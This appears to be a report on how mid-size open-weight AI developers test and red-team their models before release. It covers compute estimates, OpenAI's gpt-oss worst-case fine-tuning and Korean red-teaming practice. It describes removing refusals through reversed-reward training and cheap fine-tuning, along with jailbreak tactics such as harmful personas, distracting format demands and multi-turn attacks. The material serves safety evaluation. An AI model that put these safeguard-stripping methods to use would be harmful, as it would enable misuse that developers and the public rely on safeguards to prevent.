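# Safety practices at mid-size developers of open-weight AI models

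## The developers and what releasing weights changes

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Dozens of companies and research institutes now publish the weights of capable language models. Most of them are not frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. Those labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Users of open-weight models get cheap models that they can adapt freely, but the developer cannot correct, monitor or recall the copies they download, so most of the safety work has to happen before release.

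"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods, but many AI releases labelled "open" leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

### The developers

Twelve mid-size developers in six countries represent much of the variety in the field. Four are South Korean: LG AI Research, which belongs to the LG conglomerate and makes the EXAONE models; the mobile operator SK Telecom (A.X); the search company Naver (HyperCLOVA X); and the start-up Upstage (Solar). Four are Chinese. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou lab attached to a hedge fund, while Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax began as venture-backed start-ups. The others are Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada (Command),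 AI21 in Israel (Jamba) and the Technology Innovation Institute, or TII, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi (Falcon).

"Mid-size" means that a developer trains its own general-purpose models with far less computing power, staff or revenue than a frontier lab. This is a matter of degree, and a developer can be small by one measure and very large by another. Z.ai, still widely known by its older name, Zhipu, had revenue of RMB724.3 million in 2025 ($105 million, as converted by China Daily, 2026), according to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, issued under its stock exchange name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. It spent more than four times as much, RMB3.18 billion, on research and development. Yet investors valued the company at over HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) on 22 June 2026, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion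 after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026).

Four weeks later, the company had lost more than half of that value. Its shares fell 28.49% on 17 July and another 19.56% on 20 July, leaving it worth about HK$414.6 billion, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Repricing*. Those figures imply a market value of about HK$515 billion, or some $66 billion, between the two falls. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) attributes the collapse to a rival's product, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Market value that changes this quickly is a poor guide to what a company can spend on safety testing.

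Revenue is steadier, and by that measure these companies are far smaller than the frontier labs. Z.ai took in $141.95 million in the first half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. MiniMax took in $116.6 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. The same article put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Z.ai's first-half revenue, doubled to approximate a full year, is less than 1/200 of that amount.

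For the Korean conglomerates and operators, "mid-size" refers to the model-building effort, not the parent company. SK Telecom is a large business, but it planned its flagship model's pre-training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The model is part of a government project to build "sovereign" Korean models.

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, marks the upper boundary of the mid-size group. It releases weights much as the smaller Chinese companies do, but has more resources. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) contrasts Alibaba, whose in-house cloud business can sustain whole families of models in many sizes, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have tightly limited computing power and concentrate on a single flagship. These limits plausibly affect safety work too, since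 tests need the same chips and specialists as training. Even under these limits, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked among the top three models in the world on the company's own benchmarks, as Gordon reported.

### What a download contains

A weights release consists of large files that hold the model's parameters in labelled arrays, a small configuration file that describes its architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model processes. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, has 744 billion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for a home computer, but a company can easily rent a server large enough. The arrays contain no link back to the developer, and they do nothing until a user loads them into free software that runs the model.

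In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text to those servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which other programs can call, and receive text in return. The developer charges by the token. According to Gordon's figures, a million output tokens in July 2026 cost $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable.

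In a common arrangement between these two, a third company downloads the weights and runs the service. Airbnb told Fortune that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all through "approved U.S.-based service providers". The coding company Cursor went further and built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Both look like ordinary hosted products to the end user, but the company running the service decides which filters to run and which records to keep, and the original developer may not know that the service exists.

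Most of these developers offer both downloadable weights and hosted access, and the balance between them can shift quickly. In 2025 Z.ai earned 74% of its revenue from installations on customers' own hardware or private clouds. In the first half of 2026 it earned 86% from its open platform and API, where it can see the traffic. Anyone who wants to avoid that oversight can still download the same family of models.

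### One request in two settings

A model-level safeguard is a protection trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model with this safeguard might refuse to write a program that encrypts a hospital's patient records and displays a ransom demand. A system-level safeguard, such as a filter on a hosted service, sits outside the weights.

On a well-protected hosted service, an input filter, often a smaller model, first scores a harmful request for signs of misuse. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse it because the developer trained the model on examples of refusal. If the model complies, a second filter can check the answer and withhold it. The service also records the exchange under the user's account, and staff can close the account after repeated attempts. Few services have all of these layers, but a request has to get past every layer that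 is in place. When somebody finds a wording that gets past them all, the developer can adjust the filters for every user at once.

A user who downloads the weights and runs them on a rented server has no account with the developer and leaves no log that the developer can read. There is no filter unless the user installs one, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who controls the model can trivially switch a filter off. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusal. The user can try thousands of wordings without anybody noticing, or can remove the refusal by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples.

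Tampering, a change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, is routine. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing them harder. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and standard tests often missed the change.

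Whether an attacker targeting a hospital gets working ransomware from a model depends on how well the model can program. Refusal training hides that ability but doesn't remove it. For an open-weight model, a test of how often it refuses therefore covers less of the risk than a test of what it can do once the refusals are removed.

### What the developer gives up

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluations found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can delete its own copy of the files and publish a corrected set, but people who have already downloaded the old files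 don't have to replace them.

Releasing weights ends a developer's ability to monitor use as well as its ability to recall the model. A developer that hosts its model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and enforce its rules. After publishing the weights, it does not know how many people use the model. Meinhardt and colleagues list the available indicators: download counts, the number of derived models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, and traffic on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. None of them covers copies running on private servers. Derived models also make it hard to establish who caused a harm, since each may pass through several parties in several countries, any of whom can introduce a harmful behaviour.

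Releasing weights also lets independent researchers examine a model in ways that a hosted service rarely permits, through the same access that lets users strip out refusals. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling outside safety research on a model close to the frontier. Customers can also keep confidential data on their own machines. These benefits do not restore any of the controls a developer gives up by releasing weights, and a flaw that outside researchers find in published weights stays in every existing copy.

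### How much computing went into the models

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, gives a rough common scale for developers that disclose little else. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on numbers with a decimal point; it is a count and not a speed. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each active parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

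"Active" matters because most current flagships are mixtures of experts. They split the bulk of their parameters into blocks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives 744 billion parameters in total, of which 40 billion are active, and 28.5 trillion training tokens for the base model. So

C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

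Using the total parameter count instead would give 1.3 × 10²⁶, nearly nineteen times as much, and would wrongly place GLM-5 above the compute thresholds in both European and South Korean law.

The estimate omits failed runs, the extra compute needed for long texts, and three further rounds of reinforcement learning, in which Z.ai trained GLM-5 by trial and reward. It also omits a late stage that the report describes, which used 20 billion tokens to adapt the model to an attention mechanism that needs less compute. Including that stage would raise the estimate by less than a tenth of a percent.

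The hardware gives another way to estimate the training compute of SK Telecom's A.X K2. If 512 B200 chips ran for 70 days at an assumed 40% of their per-chip peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, they performed about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Training at lower numerical precision could double that figure. The parameter counts for Kimi K3 come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and those for MiniMax-M3 come from a comparison in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

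| Developer | Flagship | Total parameters | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | FLOP per trillion tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | missing | 2.0 × 10²³ | about 2.8 × 10²⁴ (from hardware) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | missing | 6.2 × 10²³ | missing |
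| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | missing | 1.4 × 10²³ | missing |
| LG AI Research, Upstage, Naver, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere, AI21, TII, Alibaba (Qwen) | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |

"Missing" means that the table lacks a figure, though the developer may have published it. Even without a token count, the training compute per trillion tokens helps indicate whether a model passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 would pass that level after about 16 trillion tokens, little more than half of what Z.ai used for GLM-5, while MiniMax-M3 would need over 70 trillion.

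The formula may also become less accurate for newer models. Z.ai has since moved to GLM-5.4, its first flagship with a "Loop Transformer" architecture, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Looped designs pass a token through the same layers repeatedly, so a simple count of active parameters understates the computation.

### The steps of a release

A developer with a hosted service can open it first and publish the weights later. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days afterwards. For GLM-5.3, in August, Z.ai planned a gap of two weeks for additional safety evaluation, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported. With GLM-5.4, in November, it admitted subscribers to its coding plan at once, while the API was to wait for a safety assessment and the weights for an unspecified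 later date. Some users therefore had the model before that assessment was complete. Developers skip or rearrange steps in this way, but a full release runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests the model's general abilities and, in some cases, its capacity to help cause severe harm.
2. People or programs red-team the model, which means that they search deliberately for inputs that make it behave harmfully. The developer responds with refusal training, or with filters on its hosted service.
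3. The developer describes the model and its test results in a model card or technical report.
4. It chooses a licence and sometimes adds an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses.
5. It decides whether to publish the weights, and whether to do so at once or after a period of hosted access.
6. Outside testers download the published weights and run their own evaluations.

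## Safety tests before release

A full release evaluation covers what a model can do, what it refuses to do, whether it could help someone cause severe harm, and what it could do after a hostile user has modified it. Developers routinely publish results on what their models can do, since good scores attract users. They rarely publish results on what a modified version could do, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it.

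### What each kind of test measures

OpenAI ran all four kinds of test on gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025. An ability test counts how many problems with checkable answers a model gets right. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives ability scores for mathematics, science, programming, tool use and health, and for a general exam in 14 languages.

In a refusal test, testers send the model requests it should decline and count how often it declines them. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training. In another test, OpenAI gave the model conflicting instructions to see whether a user could override the company that had built a service on the model.

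Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Testers might ask a model to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol, or quiz it on practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. In cybersecurity, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) caution in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper on OpenAI's tests, that a high score on such exercises does not prove that a model could carry out a real attack. A low score is better evidence, because it indicates that the model lacks skills an attacker would need.

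A low score can also mean that the model refused to answer, so it can badly understate what the weights contain. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 because it refused. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy scored above the human experts.

Developers can test for this hidden ability by modifying the model as an attacker would, and they can also measure how much work an attacker needs to reach it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current protections. The best defences Casper and colleagues found had withstood several hundred steps of fine-tuning by independent attackers. Casper and colleagues add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes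 and cost tens of dollars.

Besides fine-tuning a model, attackers can delete some of its parameters, store its parameters at lower precision or merge it with another model, and each of these can weaken its safeguards. Developers have no standard procedure for testing against all of these attacks. Test results also depend on details such as the learning rate, and researchers measure the size of an attack in different units, such as tokens, training steps or computing power, so two developers' results may not be comparable.

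### The gpt-oss procedure

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. "High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy on severe risks. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making known biological threats.

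Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers acted as this attacker, using the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

They first removed the model's refusals. The model had learned to refuse partly through reinforcement learning, so they continued that training with the reward reversed, giving credit for answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

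For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to do research with a web browser, using public and in-house datasets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore used another of its models, o3, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

For cybersecurity, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges at high-school and university level. They used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, so that the model could not score well by remembering solutions. They also tested it in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps of an attack.

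Overall, the modified model scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the High level. In biology, it beat o3 on one benchmark by one point, and it was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI ran four further biology tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of biotechnology. On average, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on these tests, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a web browser. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either domain.

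OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the modified gpt-oss. However, OpenAI modified only its own model and tested Kimi K2, Qwen3 and R1-0528 as their developers had released them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates what the other models could do in the worst case. The comparison errs on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it would if they had been modified too.

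METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, also reviewed how OpenAI had carried out the fine-tuning experiments, but not whether it should release the weights. In the results METR discussed, ProtocolQA, a test of protocol debugging, was the only one of four biology evaluations whose baseline had not been exceeded, so the classification depended heavily on it. METR made 17 recommendations, including extra checks on that test. OpenAI reported adopting nine of them, and METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

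The procedure still had weaknesses. OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran most of the experiments and made the final decision. In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the benchmark of "existing models" keeps changing and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. However, OpenAI published enough for others to criticise its reasoning and repeat the general method.

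### How rare such testing is

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families, all released in 2025 by different organisations, for tests conducted after hostile fine-tuning. Only OpenAI reported one. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and Alibaba's Qwen3 do not mention such a test. Neither do those for the models from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, which suggests that a shortage of money or chips is not the main explanation.

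A later and wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2026, reached a similar result. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches. One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

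Casper co-wrote both reviews, so they are not fully independent, but they cover different sets of models. The second includes models released several months after OpenAI published its method, and OpenAI's example had evidently not become normal practice by then. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations.

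### What the developers report

Three mid-size developers differ in what they report in recent documents. LG AI Research reports results on a safety benchmark that measures refusals, Z.ai presents its cyber scores as achievements, and DeepSeek focuses on general ability.

| Developer and model | Safety-relevant test | Result | Sample size | Comparison models | Test after hostile modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
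| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE | KGC-Safety | 96.1 | missing | gpt-oss-120b 92.5; DeepSeek-V3.2 73.0; Qwen3-235B 66.2; EXAONE-4.0-32B 58.0 | missing |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 84.5 | 1,507 tasks | Fable 5 83.8; GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6; DeepSeek-V4-Pro 83.3; Kimi K3 80.0; GLM-5.2 77.2 | none named |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | ExploitGym (six-hour limit) | 130 tasks solved | 869 tasks | GLM-5.2 39 | none named |
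| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | ExploitBench | 54.4 | 41 tasks | GLM-5.2 24.4 | none named |
| DeepSeek, V4 | no safety section in the report's table of contents | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | missing | missing | missing | missing | none named |
| SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Cohere, AI21, TII | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |

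"None named" means that the developer's document mentions no such test. "Missing" means that the table lacks the information, though the developer may well have published it.

*K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives LG's figures for KGC-Safety, which has four categories: universal human values, social safety, Korean sensitivity and future risk. K-EXAONE had the highest total score, far above LG's earlier EXAONE-4.0-32B. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b was much smaller and came mostly from the Korean sensitivity and future-risk categories. The two models tied at 96.9 on social safety, according to the copy of the results in Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*.

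LG also announced a higher score for K-EXAONE, an average of 97.83 across the four categories, according to Digital Today. The model's highest category score in the technical report is 97.5, and an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. The announced figure must therefore come from a different run, model version or scoring method. The gap is small, but it shows why a score should be published with a description of the test.

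A more important limit is that LG compared the models as their developers released them. The improvement from 58.0 to 96.1 between two LG models indicates that the company changed how its model responds to sensitive prompts. The comparison does not show how long that change would survive fine-tuning, or what K-EXAONE could contribute to a cyberattack.

Z.ai's documentation has almost the opposite gap. Its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports that the model's "emergent cyber capability" grew faster than the company had expected. Z.ai ran the CyberGym test without web tools and allowed access only to essential sites, so that the model could not look up the answers. A frontier lab might have put these careful measurements of a potentially dangerous ability in the safety part of a system card, but Z.ai lists them among its coding and office-work benchmarks. The card names no refusal test, no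 biology test and no test after hostile modification.

Z.ai has since endorsed a stricter standard, in guidelines it published in November 2026 with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls worst-case capability tests under hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training, yet it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks within the six-hour limit. Tests of GLM-5.2 alone would have missed most of that increase.

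DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in 2025, when the paper on it went through peer review. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 (2026) has sections on standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and programming agents, but none on safety. Peer review may explain part of the difference, since referees can ask for tests that a company would not otherwise publish. If so, a developer that issues its own reports has little outside pressure to repeat such tests for the next model.

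### Not reported and not done

Developers may run tests that they do not report, as Casper and colleagues note about their own table, and there is some evidence of this in China. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The scope and date of the evaluation were not public. Sarah Sun, who directs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, contrasted Chinese companies' discretion with the practice of American labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to support fundraising.

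GLM-5.3 is a clearer case because Z.ai helped write the account by Tse and colleagues. According to that account, the company let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The model card contains no results from those evaluations, so Z.ai did more than the card shows, though how much more is hard to judge.

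For somebody deciding whether to build on a model, an unpublished safety test is almost the same as no test. Hospitals and banks cannot learn from an unpublished test which weaknesses to guard against, and outside researchers cannot check whether the testers tried hard enough. Unpublished tests can still protect the public if they lead a developer to delay or change a release. A report that doesn't mention safety tests is therefore only weak evidence of negligence, though it is good evidence that users need to do their own testing.

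### Lighter tests for trailing models

Most mid-size developers release models that are less capable than the best closed ones, which gives them an argument for testing less. The argument rests on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. A model adds little marginal risk if its abilities are already available elsewhere at low cost. Tse and colleagues partly accept this reasoning. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard protocols for those that match them, and simplified evaluation for those well below them.

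Developers that trail the frontier can also use the results of tests that others have run. In 2024 the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, observed that closed models were a good indication of what open-weight models would later be able to do. If frontier labs have tested a given level of ability and found it tolerable, a company that reaches the same level a year later can reasonably start from their findings.

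Testing also places a burden on developers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether an evaluation justifies that burden. Lahav heads the security company Irregular, whose summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*, lists computing power, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens. At least some mid-size companies could afford a large test, however. The attacker that OpenAI simulated had a computing budget of between $1 million and $10 million, and the top of that range is about 2% of what Z.ai spent on research and development in 2025. The cost would be harder for a smaller company to bear, and finding people who can run such an experiment may be harder than finding the money.

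The main argument for testing before release is that a developer cannot take back published weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek should have tested V3.2 even though the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, because some later model will cross a dangerous threshold and the developer needs to know before releasing it. The article cites the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate even though the original was eventually withdrawn. A government check may not catch what a developer misses. According to Tech Policy Press, a new voluntary review of models before release in the United States apparently leaves out open-weight models.

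How far a model trails the best closed models also matters, and estimates differ. DeepSeek put V4-Pro's reasoning roughly three to six months behind them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April 2026 and put its overall capabilities about eight months behind. Eight months earlier was August 2025, and by then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. CAISI's estimate combines many benchmarks, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. But even with an eight-month lag, V4-Pro was close enough to a level that worried OpenAI for a biology test to be worth running.

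An average lag can hide large differences between fields. GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on most of the programming and agent benchmarks in Z.ai's comparison, but it scored slightly higher than all of them on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find vulnerabilities. Its margin over Anthropic's Fable 5 was 0.7 points in a single run, which is too little to establish a lead but shows that GLM-5.3 was clearly not far behind. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, the top model in the comparison solved 293 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai could not have known which of these abilities was near the frontier without measuring both. Z.ai was also surprised by the speed of the improvement, which is another reason not to rely on closed models to forecast what an open model will be able to do.

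Tse and colleagues add that the danger threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a closed one with the same abilities. Open weights lack the margin for error that a hosted service's controls provide, and once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the result, people with no technical training can use it. If each release is compared only with the models already available, every small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing.

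Lighter testing makes sense for a model that is well below the frontier in every dangerous field, but a developer has to run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether its model is that far behind. It can save money by making those tests less thorough. The cheapest useful version would be to remove the model's refusals, which costs little, and then run existing biology and cyber benchmarks on the modified model. OpenAI's more expensive training in each field could wait until those scores approached a level of concern.

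## Red-teaming, refusal training and filters

A developer red-teams its model to find out which requests produce harmful answers. The developer needs this information before it can retrain the model to respond differently or put a filter around it.

### The red-teaming cycle

Red-teaming usually runs as a loop. Testers write attacks, a person or program grades the model's answers, the developer turns the failures into training examples, and the testers attack the retrained model. SK Telecom describes most of this loop in the *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

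The 224 Korean attacks in SK Telecom's test set came from its annotators and an in-house red-teaming event. In 78% of them, the attacker works towards a harmful goal over several exchanges. The median attack has six messages and the longest has 78. KT, another Korean telecoms company, developed more than 30 attack techniques for its Korean test set, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). One technique assigns the model a harmful personality, and another adds demands about style or format to distract it.

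Writing long conversations like these takes skilled people's time, so this is probably the most expensive step. Exact costs are hard to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of case studies and research papers, found that a number of them did not fully report their findings or costs.

Programs can write attacks more cheaply. A generator built at KAIST, a Korean research university, found 134 distinct types of attack, against 17 for earlier technology, with a success rate of 92% (정 2026, *AI 스스로 숨은 약점 찾는다 外*). But a generator needs an automatic measure of harm to guide its search, and it will tend to miss attacks whose harm that measure doesn't detect.

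SK Telecom had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each attack a success or a failure using a fixed rubric. If each conversation takes about 5,000 tokens to grade, the whole set takes 1.1 million tokens, which costs a few dollars at common API prices. SK Telecom counted an attack as unsuccessful if the response failed the rubric's instruction-following check, so a model can look safer merely because it answers badly.

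SK Telecom then trained the model in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The company sorted safety prompts into 50 combinations of subject area and task, and generated answers that followed a written safety specification for each combination. It discarded answers that contained unsafe material or refused too readily. The roughly 83,000 safety examples made up less than 1% of the data at this stage.

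In the reinforcement learning that followed, A.X K2 generated answers to red-team prompts, and another model scored them on nine dimensions. One was how informative an answer was, so training rewarded safe and useful answers, not just refusals. Between rounds, the developers looked for the model's weakest behaviours and generated new data to correct them. LG AI Research trains for safety in a later stage, alongside chat and creative writing. Choi and colleagues describe how K-EXAONE generates several answers to each request, rules and rubrics score them, and training favours the better ones.

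The last step is to run the attacks again. SK Telecom tested its new model, its previous one and two Chinese models, with and without "thinking", a mode in which a model reasons at length before answering. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 (previous model) | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
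| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

A.X K2 resisted far more attacks than its predecessor when thinking was switched off, but with thinking on, about a third of the attacks succeeded, including more than half of those in the malicious-use category. SK Telecom measured the model's abilities mostly with thinking on, so a user who wants the advertised performance gets the weaker protection.

Thinking made GLM-5.1 much harder to attack, so long reasoning does not always weaken safety. The training data may partly explain A.X K2's results. In the main fine-tuning stage, safety examples made up 2.0% of the data without thinking but only 0.5% of the data with it. With thinking, A.X K2's lead over GLM-5.1 is 15 attacks out of 224, a gap that chance could plausibly produce.

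Rerunning a fixed set of attacks takes little effort and lets developers compare models, but a model can learn to resist familiar attacks and remain vulnerable to others. LG's K-EXAONE did very well on the company's own KGC-Safety test but scored only 60.9 on a second safety benchmark, ROK-Fortress, according to *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, LG AI Research's model card for its successor. The successor scored 99.8 on KGC-Safety and 89.5 on ROK-Fortress.

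### Local languages and local norms

A developer can translate English attack prompts into Korean, but the translated set will lack harms specific to Korea. For example, it is unlikely to include a request for help with *jeonse* fraud, in which swindlers take the very large deposits that Korean tenants pay in place of monthly rent.

Even a model that writes good Korean may apply foreign standards of harm. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a blind test that compared Upstage's Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar led by the most in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage says this is because the right answers in these areas depend on Korean norms, including which requests count as harmful. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and ordinary conversations do not test a model's resistance to attack. The same problem could also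 affect grading, because a foreign model such as GPT-5 may miss a harm that a Korean reader would recognise.

Several groups are building tests to fill this gap. *AssurAI* (2025) adapts existing lists of AI risks to Korean society. KT worked with companies, public bodies and universities on XL-SafetyBench, whose 5,500 items reflect the languages and cultures of ten countries (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). Seventeen experts took part. A developer that sells worldwide would need similar work for every market, which would be hard for a company with a small safety team.

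### Who attacks the models

Developers can red-team their models using their own staff, contractors or public contests. The table shows what is known about the developers surveyed. As in the earlier tables, "missing" does not mean that the developer disclosed nothing.

| Developer | Who attacked its models | Scale | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | staff annotators and an in-house event; public contest (2024) | 224 attacks in the in-house test set; number of testers missing | Korean |
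| Naver | its own exercises; public contest (2024); a contractor working for the government | contest: about 20,000 conversations across four models | missing |
| Upstage | public contest (2024); a contractor working for the government | same contest | missing |
| Cohere | public contest in Singapore (2024) | teams from nine countries | English and the teams' native languages |
| Z.ai | outside security partners (GLM-5.3) | missing | missing |
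| LG AI Research, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, AI21, TII, Alibaba (Qwen) | missing | missing | missing |

South Korea held its first public red-teaming event in April 2024. Participants attacked models from Naver, SK Telecom, Upstage and a smaller company, 42Maru, in seven areas, including cyberattacks, discrimination and illegal content. Naver's *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge 2024* (2024) reports more than a thousand attendees, while The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reports about 700, possibly counting only those who attacked the models. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, later used the attacks to compile a list of seven major risks. The science ministry planned to use the results in a safety framework for generative AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung,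 Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*.

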